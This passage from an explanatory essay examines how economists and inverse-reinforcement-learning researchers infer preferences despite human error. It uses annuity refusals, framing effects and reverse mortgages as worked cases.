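Economists have proposed several ways to justify the fifth step. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) begin with a cautious rule. It ranks one option above another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed. The rule doesn't rank either the annuity or the savings account above the other for the 51% whose choice depends on the description. To rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel would disregard choices made under any frame in which separate evidence shows that people misunderstand their options.

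That evidence is strong in the token game, because players who had not yet planned their savings undervalued an annuity that was designed to be the better choice. For Mr Red and Mr Gray, a researcher could ask readers of each version factual questions, such as how long Mr Gray's money will last at $650 a month and how Mr Red would pay for a new roof. If readers of the investment version got the first question wrong and readers of the spending version got the second wrong, the researcher would have to discard both versions and write a third.

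Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, instead focus on people whose choices don't change with the frame. Suppose the spending version never puts anyone off an annuity they would choose in the other version. Then 21% of people choose the annuity in both versions, 28% choose it in neither, and 51% switch. Of the 49% who choose consistently, 43% (21 out of 49) choose the annuity. If the switchers have the same preferences as the consistent choosers, 43% is also the best estimate of how many people in the whole population prefer the annuity, which is well between the survey results of 21% and 72%.

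But the switchers may differ from people who don't switch. They may know less about money, and so have smaller pensions and need an annuity more. Goldin and Reck's approach can adjust only for differences recorded in the data.

The token game offers a rough check on the method, which should find that 100% of players want the annuity. About 75% took it in the plain side-by-side version and 87% in the clearest one, so on the same reasoning 75% always take it and 13% never do. The method would conclude that about 85% of people want the annuity and that the rest prefer to earn half as much. It treats a consistent error as a preference, so it would count the regretter, who refuses under every description, as someone who dislikes annuities.

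A third approach is to find out what people choose when they are fully informed. The clearest version of the game did this by replacing the annuity with its results. For a real annuity, the equivalent would show a retiree what she could spend at each age, and what she would leave if she died at that age, with and without the contract. That is a lot to take in, and in the 2019 experiment even a little extra detail made people's valuations less consistent. Someone also has to decide whether to show her income at 95 or her estate at 70 first, and the order could affect her choice.

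Brown and colleagues (2019) roughly estimate how people would value an annuity of $100 a month if they had no such difficulties. If their story about spending savings had about eight times the effect, the average buying and selling prices would meet at about $17,000. If they instead simplified the problem by about five times as much as they had complicated it, the prices would meet at $12,000. The fair price was about $15,000. These estimates suggest that people who understand annuities value them at somewhere near the fair price, so refusing one would be a mistake for some and a sound choice for others. But nobody has tested a treatment nearly that strong, and the typical person should buy at the fair price under the first estimate but not under the second.

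### Whether there is a preference beneath the frames

All this assumes the third step, that a person has settled aims that a badly framed choice can hide. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, argue that psychology gives no reason to believe this. They say that economists who correct for people's mistakes imagine a rational agent trapped inside a fallible human being, and try to work out what that agent would choose.

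They illustrate the problem with a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever dessert is at the front. A customer who never makes an error of reasoning but has ordinary feelings may still find the cake more tempting when it is in front of him, and logic doesn't determine how much weight he should give that temptation. So even without errors, he might choose differently if the desserts were rearranged.

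A retiree could be in the same position. She likes the thought of a monthly cheque and hates the thought of handing over her savings, and each description of the annuity brings out one of these feelings. She may understand both descriptions, get all the sums right, and still lean towards the annuity after reading one and against it after reading the other. In that case she has no single true valuation of the annuity for a learner to find.

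Hershfield and colleagues come close to this position themselves. They take the effect of anchors as a sign that people's preferences are unstable and constructed as they choose. This is hard to reconcile with their view that behavioural biases hold demand below its best level, because if a retiree has no settled preference, there is no best level of demand.

One reply is that people who are undecided about some things can still be clear about others. Nobody in the token game preferred $2.50 to $5.00, and few people want to give up $200,000 to keep $100 a month. A choice that leaves someone with less of everything she cares about is a mistake, however she constructs her preferences. This argument covers only part of the annuity puzzle, because most real annuities offer more income in exchange for less cash and a smaller estate.

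Bernheim and Rangel's rule is also less vulnerable to the objection than the other methods, because it relies only on choices and doesn't require a hidden preference behind them. If a retiree understands both descriptions and still chooses differently under each, the rule leaves the two options unranked. That describes an undecided person accurately, but it gives an adviser nothing to recommend. Goldin and Reck's estimate depends more on the assumption that a hidden preference exists, since it assigns one to the people who show no sign of having it.

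Infante and colleagues' argument is strongest for retirees who still switch after understanding the contract, but nobody has measured how many there are. The experiments suggest that a good part of the switching happens because people fail to work something out, since take-up in the game rose by 12 points although the stakes stayed the same. Experience might remove some of the remaining indecision, but annuities rarely allow it because most buyers can't undo the purchase. Hershfield and colleagues mention proposals for trial periods, in which a retiree could receive the monthly income temporarily and then decide whether to keep it.

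## Learners that model human error

A learner that treats every departure from the best choice as random will interpret a consistent mistake as a preference. The natural remedy is to include the mistake in the learner's model of how people choose. Computer scientists have tried both writing in a bias that psychologists have already described and having the learner infer the bias from examples of how people behave.

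### Writing in a known bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models two kinds of error, false beliefs and inconsistent discounting. Its simulated people divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she takes the $100, because $110 tomorrow is then worth only $55 to her. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does and plans around it.

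In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the doughnut shop. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Another branch was closer to where Alice started, so she would have gone there if she had wanted doughnuts all along, and a softmax learner can only treat her walk as noise. The learner built by Evans and colleagues considers combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner. It starts without favouring any of them and uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that predict the walk. When someone buys doughnuts on two days and takes the longer route to the café on a third, it assigns a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A learner that doesn't model the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts.

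Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge similar walks. Of 50 judges, 54% (with a margin of error of 7 points) thought the walker preferred the café, which is close to an even split. Another 120, who knew the walker's usual tastes, rated explanations about temptation highest. Another 71, who knew nothing about the walker, wrote their own explanations. They favoured a false belief (he didn't know about the nearer branch) or a plain preference over explanations about temptation, and the model's three most likely explanations matched theirs.

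So the model reasons about other people roughly as people do. Matching human reasoning is a weak standard for annuities, because economists have disagreed for decades about what people's refusals to buy them mean. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

For annuities, the method would at least make a learner less confident. Because the giver and the regretter make the same choices, a learner with one weight for bequests and another for regret can infer only their sum, 2.25. If it starts by treating all values of both weights as equally likely, it ends up treating every split of that sum as equally likely, which reflects the evidence better than reporting a bequest weight of 2.25.

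### Learning the bias from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour instead of starting from a list of known ones. Behaviour alone can't separate how a person plans from what she wants, so they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, the learner is given what she wants in some of the tasks. In the other, it is given no information about what she wants but assumes that she plans nearly optimally.

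The planner in their method is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a person's moves. With known rewards, the learner works in two steps:

1. Train the network on the tasks with known rewards until it reproduces her moves, mistakes included.
2. Freeze the network. In each new task, adjust the reward until the network reproduces her moves there too.

Without known rewards, the network first learns to imitate a simulated perfect planner, and training then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

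Shah and colleagues tested this on twelve simulated people crossing small grids. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent in their discounting. Each type was simulated with and without random noise. They scored each learner by computing the best plan for the reward it had inferred, then measuring how much of the available true reward that plan collected.

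| Learner | Reward collected, all twelve people | Reward collected, perfect planner | Perfect planner's moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62% |
| Learns both, starting from a near-optimal planner | 85–86% | 86–89% | 63–64% |
| Assumes softmax choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 60% |
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61% |
| Uses an exact planner instead of a neural network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 26% |
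| Learns both, with no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72% |

Learning the planner from known rewards scored about 10 points higher than assuming softmax choice and 22 points higher than assuming perfect planning. Shah and colleagues were still lukewarm about this approach, because a neural network only approximates a planner. When the person planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned one recovered 86.9%. But the exact planner did worse on average, because it recovered less than 9% of the reward from two of the people who planned noisily.

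The learner with neither known rewards nor a starting point predicted the perfect planner's moves best but recovered almost none of the reward. This is an experimental example of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. Likewise, a learner that predicts annuity sales well may not have learned what people prefer.

### What a wrong model costs

Neither strategy will produce a perfect model of people, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose planning departed from the Bellman equation through biases such as short-sightedness, optimism or extra weight on losses. A learner that treated these people as softmax planners could reach conclusions worse than its starting guess.

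When the learner modeled the bias correctly, however, it often learned more from a biased planner than from a perfect one. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so the learner learned almost nothing about which of four rewards they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently if they cared a lot about speed, which halved the learner's uncertainty. In small random problems, every bias Chan and colleagues tried, except the one based on loss aversion, was more informative than perfect planning at some strength.

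A retiree's false belief could also help a learner infer her preferences from her annuity purchase. If she wants to leave no estate and trusts the insurer, she should annuitize all her savings however risk-averse she is, so the learner can't infer her risk aversion from her purchase. But if she wrongly believes the insurer has even a 1% chance of failing, she buys much less when she is very risk-averse. A learner that knows about her false belief can then infer her risk aversion from the amount she buys.

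*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that how someone trades off two kinds of mistake is easier to learn when her decisions are more uncertain, and that it can be learned even if she decides imperfectly. A retiree considering an annuity faces a similar trade-off, since she could buy one and die early or decline one and live long. But the method needs many decisions, and most retirees make this choice only once.

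Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one alarming result and one reassuring one. The first covers choices on a continuous scale, such as how much to annuitize. For any model and any set of recorded choices, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. That person has to be oddly drawn to the exact amounts recorded, such as $41,200 but not $41,100. Hong and colleagues reasonably doubt that anyone is like this.

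Hong and colleagues' reassuring result is that under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model. Roughly, the condition means that if improving the chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, improving it further won't make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, though the team found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

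They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the learner's model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards the way these people really flew, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. The test was fairly easy, though. The only unknown in the reward was the landing pad's position, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' own behaviour.

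For a long retirement, the reassuring bound is too loose to be much use. With two options, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.97, an error of one percentage point in a survival probability allows the model and the person to diverge by up to 89, on a scale where an even choice and a 999-to-1 choice differ by less than 3. The actual divergence may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

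### Which errors a learner can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors each standard model can tolerate. They show that a learner that assumes perfect planning can tolerate none. A softmax learner of the kind Ramachandran and Amir proposed is more robust. It still finds the best policy if people take the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever pattern their mistakes follow.

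Most players in the token game bought the annuity, so a softmax learner would correctly conclude that buying was best, even though 29% refused. But only about 12% of Americans with savings ever receive annuity income. If refusing is a mistake for most of them, the mistake is more common than the right choice, and the learner would wrongly conclude that refusing is best.

The learner may need to rank all of a person's options, not just find the best one, for example because the best one is unavailable. Then the only error a softmax learner can tolerate is a wrong noise level. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the loss from misjudging the noise grows at most with the square of the error, so the upper bound on the loss is 25 times smaller for a 10% misjudgement than for a 50% one.

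In both results, the learner can rescale the whole reward, which economists often don't allow. In the two-period fund, the learner took the value of spending as known and adjusted only the bequest reward. If it assumes σ is 1 instead of 0.1, the bequest reward needed to explain a 12% take-up rises from 1.09 to 4.68.

Errors in the discount factor or in the probabilities are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how differently they rank policies. If the learner's discount factor or probabilities are even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee that the reward it infers is less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated.

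Reward shaping explains why. Suppose a retiree's discount factor is 0.90 but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner may infer a shaped reward that adds 0.89h when she keeps her savings in cash and subtracts h a year later. At the assumed discount factor, these two terms cancel for any h. At her real discount factor, the later subtraction is equivalent to losing 0.90h today, so the inferred reward makes keeping cash worse for her by 0.01h. That is a negligible 0.05 if h is 5, but it is 5 if h is 500, which would outweigh the 0.35 that the two-period fund was worth to her.

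A learner whose reward can contain only spending and bequests cannot infer an h of 500. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still allowed. They are more skeptical of the reassuring result from Hong and colleagues, which assumes that a single reward fits the data best and measures error in a way that can treat opposite rewards as close.

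Economists' estimates suggest that the truth lies between the two papers' conclusions. Lockwood's model restricts the reward, and changing its discount factor altered the estimated value of public care far more than it altered the estimated bequest motive. A restriction can make the estimate of one part of the reward less sensitive to the assumed discount factor without doing the same for another.

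Even an exact model of a bias may not be enough to infer someone's preferences. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit one step later is 30. Suppose someone divides a value t steps away by 1 + t. She values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins if she doesn't foresee that her valuation will change. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she goes home. A retiree who always means to buy an annuity next year may be in the same position.

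The earlier result on non-exponential discounting applies to her. Even a learner given an exact model of how she discounts generally can't infer what she would do if she discounted consistently, which is what an adviser would want to know. Evans and colleagues got useful answers because they allowed rewards only at a few restaurants.

### Which annuity mistakes have a formula

Experiments and surveys have found many mistakes and biases that could lead someone to refuse an annuity. A learner can use some of them more easily than others.

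| Why she refuses | Formal model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| She is too pessimistic about her survival or the insurer | Wrong probabilities in the Bellman equation | A measure of her beliefs |
| She never gets round to the paperwork | Inconsistent discounting | A record of what she had planned to do |
| She counts the premium as lost if she dies early | Extra weight on losses | The point from which she measures a loss |
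| She forgets that she could save less | A planner that holds savings fixed | A way to tell who will forget |
| The wording, an anchor or a default puts her off | None that covers new wording | A rule linking words to choices |
| The contract is too complicated for her to value | None that is ready to use | A measure of difficulty |

Pessimism is the easiest error to write as a formula. Chan and colleagues multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A negative ω makes bad outcomes seem more likely. In the two-period fund, an ω of about −1.23 turns a real 1% chance of failure into a perceived 29%. Their formula for loss aversion is harder to apply. It treats any negative reward as a loss, but it can't represent the regretter's loss, which is a premium she paid years ago.

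The mistake of forgetting about savings can be written as a formula only because the token game exposed it. A player who makes this mistake values the annuity while still setting aside 40 tokens for the second stage. At a price of 20, that leaves her 30 for the first stage, less than the required 40, so she refuses. At a price of 10, it leaves exactly 40, and the annuity seems to be worth $3.75 on average, compared with $2.50 without it, so she buys. If 16% of players think like this and another 13% refuse at any price, the share that refused in the clearest version of the game, then 29% should refuse at the higher price and 13% at the lower. The actual figures were 29% and 12%. The 16% was chosen to fit the first figure, so only the second is a test, and the softmax rule came almost as close. But this planner also explains why more people bought when they saw the final outcomes, which softmax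 can't.

Framing is much harder to model because the planners in these models work from states, probabilities and rewards, which don't include the wording of a brochure. A researcher could add the wording to the state, but the learner would then need new data for every brochure. Evans and colleagues name framing effects among the biases that mislead learners, but don't model them.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) suggests a partial answer. In its model, a person's attention to each feature can vary between sets of demonstrations while her reward stays the same. For Mr Red and Mr Gray, the spending description might draw attention to monthly income and the investment description to access to cash, and a single reward would have to account for the answers to both. Someone would still have to decide what each description draws attention to. The method's high and low attention levels also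 come from tuning on simulated feedback, not from measurements of real people.

Of the explanations for the annuity puzzle, complexity is the least useful to a learner trying to infer preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people attend to, using small tasks and a driving simulator. A method like this could help infer the preferences of a retiree who overlooks part of a contract, but it is less likely to help with one who reads every page and still can't say what $100 a month for life is worth.

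A formula for human error can also find a bias that isn't there. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulates people who learn optimally from experience, then fits a standard psychological model that assumes constant learning rates. In the fitted model, they appear to learn too much from good news and from evidence that supports their choices, when they are only changing their minds less as evidence builds up. An annuity learner could similarly mistake a woman's sensible refusal of contracts she can't value for a bias, and correct for it.

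### From small tasks to one large purchase

The token game looks like the sort of task Shah and colleagues need, because the experimenters set the reward. A learner could observe that 29% of players refuse an annuity they should buy, and apply that error rate to the real market. If 12% of people with savings end up with an annuity, and 71% of those who should buy one do, then about 17% should buy one (12/71). But if the real error rate were 80%, the same 12% would mean that 60% should buy one.

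The error rate in the market is probably different from the rate in the game. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use different rules of thumb for each. The regretter's dread of dying early may never arise in a game where a player who "dies" loses only some tokens, so a learner trained on that game wouldn't learn to detect it. The players also had no adviser describing the product to them.

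*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring biases are also limited because they assume a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time. The paper instead studies how to infer what people want while they are still learning. This approach suits someone who chooses repeatedly while getting used to a new tool. But a retiree who buys an annuity once provides neither a settled habit nor a record of improvement from which to infer preferences.

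The other assumption Shah and colleagues tried, that people plan nearly optimally, doesn't require a game. But for annuities, it comes close to assuming what the learner was supposed to find out, because if most people are nearly right about annuities, most refusals are right too.

### Why a rough model may still be better than none

The best argument for modelling error is that a learner has to assume some model of it anyway. Softmax is itself a model of error, and usually an inaccurate one. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed softmax. Modelling bias helped even when the learner got the kind slightly wrong, for instance by assuming that a person discounts the future too heavily when she actually plans only a few steps ahead. The theorems of Skalse and Abate don't refute this, because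 they describe what can go wrong in the worst case, which may be rare.

The two-period fund example partly supports the argument. When retirees distrust the fund and have no bequest motive, a learner that assumes they trust it completely wrongly infers a bequest reward of 1.09. The retirees believed the fund had a 36% chance of failing, but a learner that assumed they believed in any chance up to about 73% would make a smaller error than one that assumed they believed in none.

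Suppose instead that retirees do trust the fund and do have that bequest reward. A learner that assumes they believe the fund has a 29% chance of failing infers only about a fifth of that reward, and would advise many of them to give up an estate they want to leave. A rough model of a mistake therefore does harm if people aren't making that mistake, though it helps if they are. The case for including distrust is fairly strong, because Briggs and colleagues measured it separately from people's purchases. Nobody has measured the regretter's mistake that way, so including it in the planner would be a guess.

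## Reverse mortgages as a second test

A learner that has worked out why retirees refuse annuities should be able to predict their choices about other products, and reverse mortgages make a good test. Like an annuity, a reverse mortgage lets a retiree spend more while she is alive and leaves less for her heirs. But an annuity buyer hands over cash and then depends on the insurer for decades, whereas a reverse mortgage borrower receives cash and the lender waits to be repaid.

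### How the loan works

More than 90% of American reverse mortgages are Home Equity Conversion Mortgages, which private lenders make and the federal government insures. *Reverse Mortgage Loans* (Nakajima and Telyukova, 2016) describes the main rules. An owner must be at least 62, live in the house, pay off any other mortgage and see an approved counsellor. She can borrow more if she is older, her house is worth more or interest rates are lower. The US housing department, HUD, counts a house's value only up to a cap, which is $1,249,125 in 2026. In the programme's early years a 65-year-old could borrow about 56% of her home's value, but a 2013 reform tightened the limits for most owners.

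The borrower can take a lump sum, monthly payments for a fixed term, monthly payments for as long as she lives in the house, or a credit line she can draw on when she likes. About 68% of borrowers choose the credit line alone. The unused part of the line grows over time.

Cocco and Lopes (2019), in *Aging in Place, Housing Maintenance and Reverse Mortgages*, put the early programme's up-front costs at about 6% of the house's value, including 2% for insurance. Interest and a yearly insurance premium then add to the debt. For example, an owner who borrows $100,000 at a combined rate of 6% a year owes $179,000 after ten years and $321,000 after twenty. The debt is due once no borrower lives in the house. If the house sells for $300,000 after ten years, the owner's heirs get $121,000. If it sells for the same price after twenty, they get nothing, but they don't owe the remaining $21,000 because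 the government insurance covers it.

The borrower still owns her house, so she has to pay property tax and home insurance and keep the building in good repair, as AARP's *Reverse Mortgages* notes. If she doesn't, the lender can demand repayment and foreclose. She can therefore lose her home even though the loan requires no monthly payments.

Few older homeowners take out reverse mortgages. The share of American homeowners aged 65 and over with one rose from about 0.2% in 2001 to a peak of 2.1% in 2011, and was 1.9% in 2013. Baily, Harris and Wang (2019) put take-up at less than 1% of eligible owners. *Who (and why) is still afraid of Reverse Mortgages?*, by Bertelli, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, reports a 2024 survey of 887 Italian homeowners over 60. Only 26% already knew of reverse mortgages, which have been available in Italy since 2005.

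### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a retiree has 40 to spend over the rest of her life and a house worth 100. She can borrow an amount L, up to 50, and the lender will take 1.5L from the sale of the house to cover the loan, fees and interest. The giver from the earlier example, who values her estate at w times its logarithm, chooses L to maximize

ln(40 + L) + w ln(100 − 1.5L)

The first unit she borrows adds 1/40 to her utility and subtracts 1.5w/100, so she borrows only if w is below 1.67. Her w is 2.25, so she refuses. The decision also depends on the house's value relative to her spending money. If the house were worth 200, she would borrow as long as w was below 3.33, so she would take a loan even with her w of 2.25.

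The regretter wants no estate. She refused the annuity because she counted her premium as lost if she died early, but a loan has no premium, only fees. Unless the fees bother her a great deal, she borrows the full 50. Loan choices therefore distinguish her from the giver, which annuity choices could not do.

The doubter also borrows the full 50 if she can take it as a lump sum, since she then doesn't need the lender to still be in business in twenty years. She would have doubts again if the lender offered only monthly payments.

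The self-insurer is harder to predict. She refused the annuity because she might need cash for care. If she expects to pay for that care while living at home, a credit line would suit her. But she may plan to sell the house to pay for a nursing home, in which case borrowing now uses up her reserve. Suppose there is a one-half chance that she will sell the house for this reason. She then borrows 31 if money for care matters as much to her as money to spend at home, and nothing if it matters more than 3.3 times as much.

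| Retiree | Annuity | Reverse mortgage | What could reverse the prediction for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver | Refuses | Refuses | A very valuable house, or a wish to give money now |
| Regretter | Refuses | Borrows | Dread of wasting the fees |
| Doubter | Refuses | Borrows | Fear that the lender will find an excuse to foreclose |
| Self-insurer | Refuses | Borrows | A plan to sell the house to pay for care |
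| Someone who can't value the contract | Refuses | Refuses | A clearer explanation |

The doubter's row applies only to fear of default. Someone who dislikes financial companies or suspects them of unfair terms will probably avoid lenders as well as insurers.

### Bequests, bills and house prices

Nakajima and Telyukova modelled retired homeowners who face uncertain health, medical bills, house prices and lifespans. They fitted the model to data on wealth, homeownership and debt from the Health and Retirement Study, then added reverse mortgages. In the model, 0.89% of owners use them, close to the actual average of 0.84% between 1997 and 2013. They then changed one feature of the model at a time.

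| Change to the model | Share of owners who borrow |
|---|---|
| None | 0.89% |
| No bequest motive | 17.17% |
| No uncertainty about medical bills | 1.03% |
| No forced moves to a nursing home | 0.95% |
| No up-front costs | 3.24% |
| No insurance, so heirs owe any shortfall | 2.71% |
| Owners expect house prices to rise by 4.5% a year | 13.21% |
| Owners expect house prices to fall by 4.5% a year | 0.02% |

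Removing the bequest motive has by far the largest effect of any change to what people want or the risks they face, as predicted for the giver. Medical bills make little difference because a large bill gives people a reason to borrow, but the possibility of one gives them a reason to wait. Medical bills also had opposing effects for the self-insurer.

The result is weaker support for a bequest motive than it looks, because the model leaves out distrust and misunderstanding. If nobody had a bequest motive but only one owner in ten understood the loan well enough to consider it, the model would predict a take-up of 1.7%, which is also close to the real figure.

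Beliefs about house prices matter almost as much as bequests. An owner who expects her house to lose value has less equity to borrow against, and demand in the model practically disappears. A learner that assumed she expected steady prices could explain her refusal by overestimating her wish to leave money. *When Should Retirees Tap Their Home Equity?* (Hambel, Kraft and Meyer-Wehmann, 2020) similarly finds that in simple models the decision depends mainly on how house-price growth and the borrowing limit compare with the household's cost of funds.

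The evidence supports the prediction that people short of cash will be more interested in reverse mortgages. In Nakajima and Telyukova's model, 2.2% of homeowners in the lowest-income fifth borrow, compared with 0.2% in the highest. Real borrowers are short of cash too. The Center for Retirement Research's *Reverse Mortgage* describes a 2014–2015 survey of people who had taken out or considered a reverse mortgage. Apart from their homes, they had little more than a car worth at most $7,000 and roughly $2,000 in the bank.

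People also seem to want flexible access to the money. *Who wants to have their home and eat it too?* (Dillingh, Prast and colleagues, 2017) found that 42% of Dutch homeowners interested in a reverse mortgage preferred a credit line and only 15% an annuity. We would expect this of self-insurers. It fits the doubter less well, because someone with a credit line still relies on the lender to pay out later.

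### Attachment to the home

A woman who wants to leave her house to her children and a woman who loves living in hers will both stay in their homes. Annuity choices provide no evidence about love of a house, so a learner trained on them would have no term for it in its reward function.

Cocco and Lopes modelled single retired homeowners whose enjoyment of their home grows with the years they have lived in it. They fitted the model to rates of homeownership, total wealth and spending on upkeep, with no reverse mortgages available, and then offered the loans to the simulated retirees. A learner trained on annuities would face the same kind of test.

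In the fitted model, someone who has lived in her house for 36 years enjoys it about as much as she would a rented one twice the size. The model predicts that 74% of these retirees still own their homes between the ages of 85 and 94, close to the actual 75%. It would predict 6% without attachment to the home and 15% without a bequest motive. Cocco and Lopes acknowledge that some of the preferences they estimate affect the data in similar ways, which makes it hard to measure each one precisely.

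When Cocco and Lopes added reverse mortgages to their model, retirees with the fitted preferences gained nothing from them. High fees are part of the reason, and so is the requirement to keep the house in repair. Real owners in their late sixties spend almost 1.8% of their home's value on upkeep each year, but those in their early nineties spend less than 1%. Owners who let a house run down are using up some of its value, and a borrower gives up that option. When the model let borrowers cut their upkeep to 1% a year, a middle-income retiree with little cash would give up 26% of that cash to have access to the loan. A learner that didn't know about the repair requirement would have to explain her refusal of the standard loan some other way.

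Attachment to the house makes the loan more attractive. With a bequest motive half as strong and the normal repair rule, the same retiree would give up 31% of her cash for access to the loan. If she also had no attachment to her house, the loan would be worth nothing to her, because she would rather sell and rent. So attachment alone doesn't explain well why someone would refuse a reverse mortgage, although an owner who loves her house also has more to lose from foreclosure.

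The model also supports the idea that owners keep the house in reserve to pay for care. Under the lighter repair rule, the loan is worth 25.9% of a low-cash retiree's money, and insurance that pays $20,000 if she has to move out is worth 2.2%. Together they are worth 32.1%, more than the sum of the two, because an owner with insurance has less need to protect her equity.

The model does less well for 2006, when house prices were high relative to incomes. For that year, it predicts that more people would benefit from a loan than took one. The model leaves out attitudes to debt, trust in sellers and difficulty understanding the product, which Cocco and Lopes suggest also affect demand.

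### Whether high costs justify refusal

The most common complaint about reverse mortgages is that they cost too much. In Nakajima and Telyukova's model, demand more than triples without the up-front costs, but 97% of homeowners still don't borrow.

Davidoff (2015), in *Can "High Costs" Justify Weak Demand for the Home Equity Conversion Mortgage?*, goes further and uses simulations to argue that the loan has often been worth more than its closing costs, even to someone who doesn't need the money. This is because a borrower never has to repay more than the house is worth. Suppose an owner opens a credit line and doesn't use it. Years later she can draw up to $250,000, but her house is worth only $200,000. She can draw the full amount before she moves out and leave the lender with the house, which makes her $50,000 better off.

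This complicates the prediction for the giver. An unused credit line protects her estate against a fall in house prices. If she understood this and the option was worth more than the fees, she should open a credit line for her heirs' sake. Her refusal would then point to misunderstanding, distrust or a reluctance to exploit the rule, rather than a bequest motive.

Cocco and Lopes disagree with the practical conclusion. They also let retirees exploit this option, and in one version people who know they are about to die draw whatever is left of the credit line. With the fitted preferences and the usual repair rule, the loan still brought no gain. They fault Nakajima and Telyukova for treating the loan as a series of short-term loans, which understates the value of the insurance.

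Lucas (2016), in *Hacking Reverse Mortgages*, also defends the owners who refuse. She estimates that borrowers pay far more than the loan's fair market value, and that lenders keep much of the difference while the government bears most of the risk. Her estimates may be compatible with Davidoff's result, since an owner who draws money early and pays interest on it for twenty years gets a worse deal than one who leaves the credit line alone until home prices fall. If so, refusing is a reasonable choice for someone who knows she won't use the loan strategically.

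### Understanding, trust and gifts

If errors are important, people's willingness to take out a reverse mortgage should depend on how well they understand it. *Reverse Mortgages* (Davidoff, Gerhard and Post, 2017) surveyed American homeowners aged 58 and over. Nearly all (97%) had heard of reverse mortgages, but their average score on a test of the main programme's terms was only 5.9 out of 13. Those who knew more about the loans, or knew a borrower, were more likely to say they would use one. People with low incomes and little saved were also more willing to borrow, but they didn't understand the loans well.

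The link between knowledge and interest could run the other way, since people who are thinking about a loan have a reason to read about it. In *Reverse Mortgages and Financial Literacy*, Choinière-Crèvecoeur and Michaud (2023) avoided part of this problem by varying the terms of hypothetical loans in a Canadian survey. People with more financial knowledge weren't more likely to want a loan at any price, but they responded more to the interest rate and to the value of the guarantee that limits the debt. In the softmax rule, this would correspond to a smaller σ for people who know more, which would make their choices better evidence of what they want.

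Bertelli and colleagues described a reverse mortgage to Italian homeowners, with a worked example, then asked whether they would consider one. About 26% said "probably" or "definitely". Each extra correct answer on a nine-question test raised the predicted chance of one of these replies by about 5 percentage points.

In a small experiment within the Italian survey, a random half of the respondents read that the state would pay the interest or expenses. In the worked example, a couple borrow €250,000, their debt grows to about €700,000, and their house sells for €800,000, which leaves €100,000 for their son. If the state paid all the interest, he would get €550,000. An owner who cared about her heirs should find the loan far more attractive on those terms, but the statement had no measurable effect on respondents' interest in the loan. They may have overlooked it or found it confusing, because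 the rest of the description said that the sale of the house would repay the interest.

Surveys give mixed results on trust. Of the Italians who were unsure or not interested, 24% said they didn't trust lenders, and these people were about 9 points more likely to rule out a loan completely. But only people who had already expressed doubts were asked, so some may have named distrust to justify a dislike they had for other reasons. Bertelli and colleagues report that the Dutch study found no significant link between trust in banks and interest in reverse mortgages. They also point to past frauds against older borrowers as a possible source of distrust. An owner who has heard of such cases may have a reasonable belief that lenders can't be trusted, even though the lender pays first.

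The survey evidence on bequests is just as mixed. According to Bertelli and colleagues, American owners with a bequest motive were less interested in the loan, but a British study found no such effect. In the Italian survey, owners whose children or grandchildren wanted the house were no less interested, but the heirs' wishes are a weak measure of the owner's bequest motive.

The timing of a gift matters more clearly. Italians who felt financially responsible for their grandchildren's future were about 8 points more likely to be interested in a reverse mortgage. In the Dutch study, wanting to leave a bequest had no significant effect at first, but interest among people who wanted to leave one rose significantly when the researchers described the loan as a way to give money to children and grandchildren. This could be a framing effect, or a sound response to new information if people hadn't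 thought of using the loan that way.

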